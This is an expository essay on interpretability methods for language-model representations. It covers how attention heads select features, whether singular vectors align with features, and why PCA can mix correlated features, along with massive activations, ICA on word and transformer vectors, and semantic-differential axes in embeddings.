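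The query and key matrices affect the scores only through the product Ω = W_QᵀW_K, because qᵢ · kⱼ = hᵢᵀΩhⱼ. Similarly, what the head copies depends only on W_OW_V. In GPT-2 both products are 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so each ignores at least 704 dimensions of the vector it reads. The two products can ignore different dimensions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches on one property and copies another. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream" because the sounds match, and copies the line break.

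### The case for selection

A residual-stream vector holds information about meaning, grammar, spelling and position, and most of it is irrelevant to any one head. Presumably, training adjusts each head's matrices to keep the relevant features and drop the others.

Grindrod's account of how context changes word meaning allows for this but does not go as far. The token embedding of "rock" in BERT, an older language model, has both "boulder" and "punk" among its nearest neighbours, and attention has to adjust it to the context. Training determines which contextual information a head uses by setting the query, key and value matrices, and the architecture does not restrict the choice. With many heads, some could in theory specialise in words like "rock" and others in syntax. Grindrod leaves open whether attention removes, adds or modifies information in the token embedding.

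Experiments on trained models do find that heads select some information and ignore the rest. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) took 80 heads in Llama-2-7b that copy a word's meaning from earlier in the text, summed their W_OW_V matrices, and applied the sum to the vectors of individual words. On analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing", this raised accuracy from 47% to 80%, and accuracy held up when they reduced the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to rank 256. The information that these heads ignore had evidently been interfering. Heads that copy exact tokens helped instead with changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Turning a noun into its plural worked with both groups, so they do not divide the features cleanly.

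In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied the queries and keys of heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. For each category, they averaged the matrix qkᵀ over matching items, subtracted its average over non-matching items, and took the SVD of the difference. Each of five categories gave a single pair of directions. This is weaker evidence that the heads represent each category in one dimension than it seems, because the difference has to be close to rank 1 whenever the queries for a category barely vary. Their intervention is more informative. Swapping two items' coordinates within the five-dimensional span of these directions shifted attention from one item to the other far more than swapping within a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention did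 not shift, so the heads must use other information too.

Several heads can select the same feature. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that every concept tested had at least one head whose matching and copying both followed the concept's direction, with a median of six heads per concept. One head can also serve several features. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that broke off after a second "Aunt Mary". The relevant heads matched "Mary" with "token after Mary" and, independently, matched the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name with itself. Luger and colleagues also found a head that is less specialized than the line-break head. It links the two halves of years such as "1" and "776", the pieces of long words, and each line break to the previous one.

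The attention head may not be the right unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts, so that only a few would be needed for any given input. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads.

### Three features in two dimensions

To see what a projection can and cannot do, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, with animacy, number and tense each on its own orthogonal axis. A verb has the vector (x, y, z), where x is 1 if its subject is animate, y is 1 if the subject is plural, and z is 1 if the verb is in the past tense. The attention head projects this vector onto two dimensions, with coordinates x and (y + z)/√2.

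| Verb | Animacy x | Number y | Tense z | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog *is* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the dogs *are* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| the dog *was* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| the dogs *were* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| the stones *are* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The head isolates animacy perfectly, but it maps grammatical number and tense, which have orthogonal codes in the residual stream, to the same code, (0, 0.71). "The dogs are" and "the dog was" therefore give identical outputs, so no function of the head's two output values, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish a present plural from a past singular.

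The model as a whole has lost no information, because the head adds to the residual stream without erasing it. A second head that reads (y − z)/√2 would also mix number and tense, but both could be recovered from the two readings together.

To generalise, let P be a matrix with m orthonormal rows. Its null space is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. Two vectors give the same output exactly when their difference lies in the null space. If h is a sum of feature codes aᵢ with strengths xᵢ, then

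Ph = x₁Pa₁ + x₂Pa₂ + …

so P removes a feature completely only if the feature's code lies entirely in the null space. To see what happens to the features that remain, let nᵢ be the part of aᵢ that lies in the null space. Then

Paᵢ · Paⱼ = aᵢ · aⱼ − nᵢ · nⱼ

If two codes are orthogonal, their overlap after the projection is −nᵢ · nⱼ, where nᵢ and nⱼ are the parts that P discards, so the codes stay orthogonal only if those parts are orthogonal too. Animacy loses nothing, so it stays separate from the others. Number loses (0, ½, −½) and tense loses (0, −½, ½). The dot product of these is −½, so the projected codes have an overlap of ½. Each projected code also has a squared length of ½, so the two are parallel.

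A projection therefore removes what lies in its null space and does not by itself separate what remains. Depending on the subspace, it can also separate two overlapping codes, unlike in this example, if their overlap lies in the part it discards. If a head in GPT-2 read a random 64-dimensional subspace, two features with orthogonal codes would typically have a cosine of about 0.12, positive or negative, after projection. Separating them better than that requires training to produce a more suitable subspace. Real query and key matrices also stretch some directions more than others, which changes the angles further.

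Luger and colleagues found this kind of mixing in another Claude 3.5 Haiku head, one that helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. The feature for "correct answer" is nearly orthogonal in the residual stream to features that mark relevant content in other settings, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Their best guess is that the head's general job is to find content that the model is about to repeat. If so, the mixing is useful because it lets the head treat several features as interchangeable.

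Projections can even turn a positive cosine similarity negative. In a third head, the vectors for countries and their own cities have an average cosine of +0.17 in the residual stream. After the query matrix is applied to the countries and the key matrix to the cities, the average falls to −0.47, while the average for countries and foreign cities is about zero. In sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was actually foreign, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time.

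### When singular vectors align with features

If a head does select features, an analyst would like to find them from its weights. Looking at the 64 coordinates of the queries won't help, because one can rotate the query and key spaces together without changing any score. The SVD of Ω avoids this problem. With singular values σₖ and singular vectors uₖ and vₖ, the score before division by √m is

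qᵢ · kⱼ = σ₁(u₁ · hᵢ)(v₁ · hⱼ) + σ₂(u₂ · hᵢ)(v₂ · hⱼ) + …

Each term tests for one direction in the attending token and one in the token it might attend to. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask when these directions are features.

Their main theorem covers a head that should attend when feature x₁ is present in one token and feature y₁ in the other. Let Σ_X be the sum of xxᵀ over all features x that can occur in the attending token, and define Σ_Y likewise for the other token. After training, Ω has rank 1 and its singular vectors are

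u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

The inverse matrices correct for overlap with other features. In the earlier example of stones and dogs, the animal code was (1, 0) and the plural code (0.6, 0.8). Here Σ_X⁻¹ turns the animal code into (1, −0.75), which is the linear probe for "is an animal" and lies 37 degrees away from the code. In general, then, the theorem implies that singular vectors align with probes. Probe and code coincide if the features are isotropic, meaning they spread evenly over all directions, so that Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix.

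The proof also assumes more than the informal statement suggests, because the target scores come from a rank-1 matrix already built from these corrected vectors. The theorem shows that training recovers this matrix and no other, but it does not derive the correction from the rule "attend when both features are present" alone.

Franco and colleagues trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while a single head learned to attend to one pair of them. The head's first singular vectors lined up with that pair, and the two features moved to directions orthogonal to the other features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, the singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs, in order of the pairs' importance to the attention scores. When there were more relevant pairs than the head had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the singular vectors with the smallest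 singular value, and the head could no longer distinguish them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues saw similar mixing in their small model when two variables needed more dimensions than the head had.

Real features are far from isotropic. A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment if the deviation from isotropy, measured as the largest relative excess or shortfall in any direction, is small. When both tokens deviate equally, the bound is informative only for deviations below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues used the directions learned by sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for GPT-2's features and measured deviations of 10 to 55. They then imposed deviations of up to 50 on their small model, and the average cosine between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is better than the theorem guarantees, but in ten dimensions even a random direction has a cosine of about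 0.6 with the closest of ten orthogonal axes.

In a real model nobody knows the features beforehand, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If each relevant feature has its own singular vector and a token contains few relevant features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of the head's preference for that token over the others. They examined 12 heads in Pythia-160M on a prompt in which Simon and Andrew work at a restaurant and Simon gives someone a basketball. The prompt ends just before the recipient's name, and the model correctly continues with "Andrew". Typically one to four terms were enough to account for the full preference, and the number fell during training. GPT-2 gave similar results on 128 prompts of this type. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values destroyed the pattern, so a few large singular values alone do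 not explain it. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, which is evidence against ranking features by singular value.

This is good evidence that the singular vectors of these heads are special directions, but not that each represents a single feature. A head that read (number + tense)/√2 along one singular vector would also produce a single large term for "was", and the term would be just as large for "are". Another weakness is that the count stops once the chosen terms add up to the full preference, so the remaining terms may be sizeable and cancel one another. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors may follow directions that many features share.

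### The invariant-subspace theorem

Heads copy information through the linear map W_OW_V, and the model produces its predictions through another linear map, the unembedding. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that these linear maps force features into fixed subspaces. Their theorem concerns a feature f that takes the same value in at least two contexts and that a linear map W makes available. Formally, there must be a vector φ such that, for every context c,

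φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c))

where g turns the feature's value into a number. The conclusion is that there is a subspace, the same for all contexts, that contains all the information about f in h(c).

The proof sets w = Wᵀφ, so the left-hand side becomes w · h(c). Two contexts with the same value of f must then have the same dot product with w, so their representations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. But this is nearly what the theorem assumed, because a feature that can be read in every context with one fixed vector w is, by definition, readable along the line through w. The theorem does not explain why the feature became linearly readable.

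In one experiment that bears on that question, they trained two-layer transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear unembedding with a small non-linear network. A model could reach about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. With other random starting weights, the numbers formed a circle and the probe succeeded. A model with a non-linear output therefore doesn't need linearly readable features, which fits the view that linear outputs encourage them.

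The theorem also does not show that different features have separate subspaces. In the three-feature example, number, tense and their sum are all linearly readable, so by the theorem each has a line, and all three lines lie in one plane. Any two of them meet only at the origin, but this is true of any two distinct lines through the origin and does not make them orthogonal. A feature can be readable without having a code of its own, as the example of stones and dogs showed.

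Saurez and colleagues also argue that a word's own vector points along the direction of the feature it names, so that the vector for "France" should identify "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This also assumes that one feature dominates the word's vector. In Llama 3 8B, class names did resemble descriptions of their own class more than those of other classes in roughly 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset. Used as a classifier with no training, the class names identified the right one of six animal classes 84% of the time and the right one of six emotions 52% of the time. The smallest version of GPT-2 scored 25% and 17% on the same tasks, where guessing would give 17%. All these accuracies are for the best head on each task, which overstates the method's accuracy because Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads to choose from.

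The class directions in this classifier appear to overlap. Saurez and colleagues subtract the average of the class names before using them, to remove shared features such as being a country. Even after this step, a learned transformation that pushes the class names further apart improved accuracy on six of the eight tasks in Llama 3 8B, and raised it from 84% to 94% for animals.

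## Why principal components can mix features

A model could give every feature its own code, as in the third premise, and PCA could still fail to find the codes. PCA uses only the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, so the fourth premise, that PCA recovers the codes, depends on how the features contribute to that matrix.

### When PCA returns the features

Suppose the activation vectors follow the linear formula h = c + x₁a₁ + … + xₘaₘ, and every code aᵢ has length 1. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the codes, and K the covariance matrix of the strengths x₁ to xₘ. The covariance matrix of the activation vectors is then

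C = AKAᵀ

If the codes are orthogonal, Aᵀaᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If the strengths are also uncorrelated, K has their variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Together these give

Caᵢ = AKAᵀaᵢ = Var(xᵢ)aᵢ

so each code is an eigenvector of C, with the variance of its feature as the eigenvalue. If no two features have the same variance, C has no other eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, apart from changes of sign and length. PCA then returns exactly the codes, ordered by the variance of their features. Noise that is equally strong in every direction does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue.

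PCA can return the full set of codes only if all three conditions hold. Principal components are orthogonal, so they cannot include two codes that overlap. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so they cannot be the strengths of two correlated features. And if two variances are equal, rotating the two codes within their plane gives an equally valid pair of components, as with the tied singular values in the four-word table.

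Correlation is probably the most common problem in text. Let x be how legal a text's subject is and y how formal its style is, and give them orthogonal codes. Legal texts tend to be formal, so suppose that x has variance 4, y has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, which is a correlation of 0.5. Along a direction at angle θ from the legal code, the variance is

4cos²θ + sin²θ + 2 sinθ cosθ

The variance is largest where tan 2θ = 2 × 1 / (4 − 1) = 2/3, so the first principal component lies about 17 degrees from the legal code. A text's score on it is 0.96x + 0.29y. An analyst would probably label this component "legal", but a letter that is two units more formal than average, and no more legal, scores 0.58 on it. The second component must be orthogonal to the first, so it is off by the same 17 degrees. Its score is 0.96y − 0.29x, so a contract scores as less formal than a letter in the same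 style.

For variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂), so the gap between the variances matters as much as the covariance.

| Variance of x | Variance of y | Covariance | Angle between first component and code of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 17° |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 32° |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 32° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 45° |

The component turns almost twice as far in the fourth row, where the correlation is below 0.1, as in the second row, where it is 0.5. When the variances are equal, any positive covariance turns the component by the full 45 degrees. PCA then returns the sum and the difference of the two features.

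Chance correlations have the same effect. If two features are truly uncorrelated and have variances of 1.1 and 1, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens will typically have a covariance of about 0.01, which turns the first component by about 6 degrees. With 100 tokens, the typical covariance is 0.1 and the angle is about 32 degrees. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a real sample contains less information than the same number of independent tokens.

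In the example of stones and dogs, the codes for "is an animal" and "is plural" overlapped because they were only 53 degrees apart. If "stone", "dog", "stones" and "dogs" are equally frequent, the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first principal component then lies exactly halfway between the codes, so "dog" and "stones" get the same score, 0.89. The second component lies along the difference between the codes, and both "stone" and "dogs" score zero on it. If one feature had much larger variance, the first component would lie close to that feature's code. The second component would still be orthogonal to the first, which would put it at least 37 degrees from the other code.

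### Variance and meaning

Even when PCA returns a feature, its rank is a poor measure of the feature's importance, because PCA ranks components by variance. A yes-or-no feature that is present in a fraction p of tokens, with strength s, has variance s²p(1 − p). If s is 1, a past-tense feature in 10% of tokens has a variance of 0.09, while a feature for Turkish text in one token out of 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. PCA therefore ranks the Turkish feature lower, although it should affect nearly every prediction the model makes in a Turkish text.

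The same formula allows a very rare property to come first if its strength is large enough, and this happens regularly in transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, investigated why almost any two words look similar in the later layers of models such as GPT-2 and BERT when similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They found that one to five coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated the measure. In one late layer of BERT, removing one of the 768 coordinates changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

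These coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, another transformer, hardly changed the model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel instead rescaled every coordinate to have the same variance, similarities between words moved closer to human ratings in almost every layer. The representations already contained the semantic information, in directions with much less variance.

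### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced the most extreme values to individual tokens. They called a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the typical size. In Llama 2 7B, a layer's output for a given text has at most four such values, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,500, while the median size is 0.2.

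A rough calculation shows how one extreme value can dominate PCA. A coordinate that equals 2,500 at one token in 4,096 and is near zero elsewhere has a variance of about 1,500. If the other 4,095 coordinates have variances of about 0.25 each, their total is about 1,000. That one token would therefore make a single coordinate account for about 60% of the total variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component holds 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of real models.

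The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. They therefore act as constants, which the model stores in tokens with little meaning of their own. The harmless removals in GPT-2 and XLNet are consistent with this, since they took place in the final layer, where few or no later computations could depend on the constants.

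*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two early blocks write the constants into the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. The source is usually a feed-forward block whose output in an affected coordinate is close to λ(s · h)², where h is the token's vector, s is a particular direction and λ is very large. The output is enormous for a token whose vector points along s and almost zero for other tokens. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they rise together in fixed ratios. PCA collects them into one component because values in fixed ratios lie on a single line. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the trigger down to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block.

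Changes to the architecture can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so a model doesn't need a dominant first component to predict text well. When a model has such a component, it mainly separates the first token and a few punctuation marks from all other tokens. This distinction is real, but it is evidence against the idea that a transformer's leading dimensions are its main semantic factors.

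### Removing the leading components

If variance measured meaning, a dominant first component should hold much of a model's knowledge. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, tested this by comparing transformers with state-space models, which have no attention heads and instead carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. They paired the transformer Pythia-1.4B with the state-space model Mamba-1.4B, and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B. The models in each pair split text into tokens the same way.

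On about 500,000 vectors from educational web pages, the first principal component held a far larger share of the variance in the transformers than in the state-space models, which spread their variance over more directions in all but the final layers. In Jamba2, a hybrid that alternates attention and state-space layers, the first component's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the state-space layers that followed, which suggests that attention is responsible for the difference.

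They then studied facts using LAMA TREx, a dataset that pairs 41 kinds of relation, such as genre and official language, with sentences from Wikipedia. For example, one sentence describes The Simpsons as an American sitcom, and "sitcom" is the answer for genre. For each relation, they recorded the vectors at the last token of the answer, computed their principal components, and trained linear probes to identify the answer. One set of probes used only the top k components, and another used everything except the top k.

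Removing the top principal components lowered probe accuracy, and so did keeping only those components. In each case the drop was similar in both kinds of model, even though the leading component dominates the variance in transformers. Probes limited to a fixed number of learned dimensions also performed about equally well in both. The information is therefore spread over many components in both architectures, including the top ones, and the dominant direction does not hold a disproportionate share of it.

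The experiment has two weaknesses. The components came from each relation's own vectors, which seldom include the first token of a text, so the direction that dominates general text may not have been among those removed. And because the vector belongs to the answer itself, a probe can succeed by detecting the word "sitcom" without using any information about The Simpsons. The result is better evidence about where models represent words than about where they represent facts. As Ben-Artzy and Schwartz acknowledge, it also concerns only what a probe can read, not what the models use.

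### What PCA plots can show

PCA is more reliable for showing where groups of vectors lie. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* plots what attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, and the two kinds of output occupy separate regions. Scaling every vector to length 1 did not remove the separation, so it is not just a difference in length. The separation also appeared with UMAP, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

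Two groups that are far apart in a projection are also apart in the full space, so this finding holds even if neither axis of the plot means anything. But groups that overlap in the plot may be well separated in the other 766 dimensions.

The experimenters had to leave the first token of each text out of these plots because its vector is so long that it would have hidden everything else. Most of the remaining structure relates to the architecture. One plot shows how the vectors change from layer to layer, and another shows the wave-like pattern of GPT-2's position vectors, which appears in each of the first six components. For several plots, including the PCA plots of the split, the experimenters averaged the vectors over many passages before projecting them. Averaging makes the plots clearer but removes most of the differences between passages, and with them most of the semantic content.

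### Independent component analysis

PCA mixes features partly because it uses only variances and covariances. Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses other properties of the distribution to find components that are statistically independent, which means that knowing one tells you nothing about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², then x and y are uncorrelated even though x determines y.

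ICA usually begins with PCA and then divides each component's score by its standard deviation. This step, called whitening, gives a vector z whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If R is any rotation, the covariance matrix of Rz is

R I Rᵀ = I

so every rotation of whitened data is also uncorrelated with variance 1, and covariances give no reason to prefer one over another. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution as possible. The reason is that sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are likely to be the unmixed ones.

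For example, two independent features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability form the four corners of a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. These are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero. A common measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. It is −2 for the original features and −1 for the mixtures, so ICA picks the original features. If both features were Gaussian, the plot would be a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and ICA could not tell the features from their mixtures.

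If the words "stone", "dog", "stones" and "dogs" are equally frequent, they also form a square after whitening. ICA therefore recovers animacy and plurality exactly, although their codes overlap and their variances are equal. For each feature, it returns a probe for reading the feature and a separate code for writing it. PCA cannot do this here because each of its components serves as both. But ICA's components are uncorrelated by construction, so they cannot match correlated features such as legal subject and formal style, which have a correlation of 0.5.

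Statistically independent components aren't necessarily meaningful either. In the four-word table of dogs, sharks, tulips and oaks, SVD could equally well return the mammal/fish and flower/tree distinctions or the two meaningless mixtures. ICA based on kurtosis selects the mixtures. Mixtures A and B are independent, since each of the four combinations of signs occurs once, whereas the meaningful distinctions are dependent, since mammal/fish is zero exactly when flower/tree is not. The excess kurtosis is −2 for each mixture and −1 for each meaningful distinction.

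The preference reverses if most words belong to neither category. Suppose mammal/fish applies to 5% of words and flower/tree to another 5%. The excess kurtosis is then 17 for each distinction and only 7 for each mixture. ICA therefore has a better chance of separating features that are rarely active, as many features of language are.

### Independent components of word vectors

ICA has worked quite well on word vectors. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied it to 300-dimensional word2vec-style vectors. One component was highest for words such as "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and another for words such as "cars" and "ferrari". Most words had large values on only a few components; "ferrari", for example, was high on those for cars and Italian things.

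The interpretability test added a random intruder to the five highest-scoring words on each component, then compared the intruder's distance from the five with the distances among the five. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is as close to the five words as they are to each other. The average ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.13 for PCA, and 1.26 for varimax, an older method that rotates components to make their values sparser.

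They also checked whether different languages yield the same components, by running ICA on each language separately and then matching the components with translation pairs. They then tried to translate English words into five languages by finding the nearest vector in each. The correct translation ranked first 19% of the time with ICA and less than 1% with PCA. On vectors that earlier researchers had already aligned across languages, the figures were 43% and 2%. A linear map trained on translation pairs reached 85% and 79% on the two sets of vectors, so the languages share the components only in part. Still, ICA found the axes for each language separately, and axes that reflected only the quirks of one corpus would not have matched at all.

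In Musil and Mareček (2024), *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, three annotators each saw the four most extreme words in one direction of a component, together with an intruder, and tried to pick out the intruder. They succeeded for 42% of directions with ICA and 31% with the original word2vec coordinates, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The ICA figure understates how interpretable the components are, because a concept such as "cars" has no natural opposite, and so a component usually has a meaning in only one of its two directions.

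The language model GPT-3.5 judged principal components, which the annotators did not. Out of 1,024 directions for each method, it found the intruder for 467 with ICA, 292 with word2vec's original coordinates and 274 with PCA. PCA did no better than the original coordinates, which are arbitrary. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA puts as much information as possible into its first few components and leaves mostly noise in the rest.

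The components are only approximately independent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured the remaining dependence by averaging Sᵢ²Sⱼ², where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are a word's scores on two components. This average is 1 if the two components are independent. It was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, which means that words with extreme scores on one tend to have extreme scores on the other. It was 0.99 for the dishes component and one about statesmen.

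The remaining dependence between components reflects how closely they are related in meaning. Oyama and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was more closely related to a given one. It chose the component with the highest value of this measure 69% of the time, and one picked at random from those with low values 27% of the time. Related topics were still linked after ICA had removed every correlation it could, so the assumption that text has independent sources is false, though close enough to be useful.

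### Independent components in transformers

Until recently, there was little evidence on whether ICA works on the activation vectors of language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to a million residual-stream vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Massive activations caused problems here too. On the raw vectors of GPT-2 Small, the standard algorithm reached a stable solution in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every vector to length 1 beforehand raised the number to 8 but discarded any information in the lengths. Also accepting layers in which 95% of the components were stable raised it to 10.

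To see whether the components had meanings, they drew 50 at random from each of the three models. Annotators could label 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. Some components responded to a single word such as "after", while others depended on the wider context, such as one for talk about video games. A second annotator then tested the 127 confident labels on new sentences, only some of which fitted the label. The video-game component was the strongest of all components at the tested word in a sentence of advice about when to fight a dragon, but ranked 634th in a sentence of the same form about dinner. The second annotator judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported.

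This meets the standard that a label should predict scores on examples that its writer has not seen. The audit covered only ICA components, so it does not show how many principal components would have passed. A separate test included PCA and used eight classification datasets, such as news articles sorted by topic. For each dataset, the experimenters trained a probe on only the few components that best distinguished a class. ICA gave consistently higher accuracy than PCA in all three models and was competitive with published sparse autoencoders.

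Individual features were still spread across several components. Liu and Han examined four occurrences of "bank" in one paragraph and found no component that separated river banks from financial ones. Each occurrence had a different mixture of components for finance, water, places, the preceding word and repetition. ICA also cannot return more components than the space has dimensions, and in some layers it could return only half that number or fewer. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, ICA must omit or blend some of them.

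### What recovery has to assume

ICA relies on the assumption that features combine linearly. Independence determines the sources up to order, sign and scale if the linear mixture can be inverted, at most one source is Gaussian, and there are no more sources than dimensions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this guarantee no longer holds if the mixture can be any smooth function.

Any two continuous variables h₁ and h₂ can be transformed into independent ones by replacing h₁ with its percentile rank, and h₂ with its percentile rank among cases with the same value of h₁. The new variables are independent because the second is uniformly distributed for every value of h₁. Starting with h₂ instead generally gives a different independent pair. Finding independent components with a non-linear method therefore does not show that they are the original sources.

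In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a related result about disentangled representations, in which each coordinate is supposed to capture one factor of the data. Even if the true factors are independent, infinitely many transformations mix all of them while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. For two factors, one can convert each to a Gaussian variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert both back. A model built on the mixtures would generate the same data as one built on the factors, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish them. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on image datasets and found that the random starting weights and settings mattered more than the choice of method.

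The two theorems show that an unsupervised method is not guaranteed to find features just because they are present. They do not rule out recovering features from a transformer. Where the linear representation hypothesis holds, it supplies the assumption that ICA needs about mixing, and labelled examples can supply information that the vectors alone do not. PCA succeeds if features are uncorrelated and have orthogonal codes and distinct variances. ICA drops the conditions on codes and variances but requires features to be independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. It is hard to find two properties of text that are independent. For example, legal texts are formal, recipes mention both food and quantities, and the names of kings occur alongside dates.

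## Features that overlap because their meanings are correlated

People tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. PCA and ICA have trouble separating correlated features like these even if a model gives each one its own code. The codes may also overlap if training compresses what the features have in common, and that overlap would count against the third premise. Psychologists have measured these correlations since the 1950s, so researchers can compare a model's geometry with human ratings.

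### The semantic differential

In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum describe the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people rate concepts on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives. In the first large study, 100 students rated 20 concepts, such as "mother", "tornado" and "fraud", on 50 scales. The researchers used factor analysis, a method related to PCA, to look for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations between the scales.

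They found three interpretable factors. Evaluation (good or bad) accounted for 34% of the total variance, potency (strong or weak) for 8% and activity (fast or slow) for 6%. The three middle columns below show each scale's loadings, which are its correlations with the factors. The sum of a scale's squared loadings is the share of its variance that the factors explain.

| Scale | Evaluation | Potency | Activity | Variance explained |
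|---|---|---|---|---|
| good–bad | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 79% |
| kind–cruel | 0.82 | −0.10 | −0.18 | 71% |
| brave–cowardly | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 64% |
| strong–weak | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 46% |
| fast–slow | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 49% |

Some scales load on more than one factor. Brave–cowardly, for example, loads mostly on evaluation but also substantially on potency. The predicted correlation between two scales is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For brave–cowardly and kind–cruel, this is 0.66 × 0.82 − 0.44 × 0.10 − 0.12 × 0.18, or about 0.48. Evaluation contributes 0.54, and the other two factors reduce the total slightly.

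The factors are orthogonal because Osgood and colleagues kept them orthogonal during rotation. But they had difficulty finding scales that were unrelated to evaluation, and noticed that "good", "strong" and "active" tended to go together. The size of the first factor also depends on the choice of scales. They took most of the scales from adjectives that students had given in response to common nouns, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were clearly evaluative.

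A second study tested whether the factors were due to the 20 concepts. In it, 40 students matched the adjectives directly, without the concepts, for example by choosing whether "relaxed" or "tense" goes better with "sharp". The main factors reappeared, but they left about half of the variance in the original ratings unexplained. Some of that variance was measurement error, and some presumably reflected further dimensions of meaning.

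### Antonym axes in token embeddings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the embedding matrices of the open Gemma 3 language models. They used 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and 301 words, each a single token in the models. The human ratings came from a recent survey of 1,750 Americans, with an average of 24 people rating each word on each scale.

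To find a direction for each scale, they chose ten pairs of antonyms, scaled the difference between the two token embeddings in each pair to length 1, and averaged the results:

d = (1/10) Σⱼ (pⱼ − nⱼ) / ‖pⱼ − nⱼ‖

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the embeddings of the positive and negative words in pair j. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its embedding and d. These scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the human ratings, depending on the scale.

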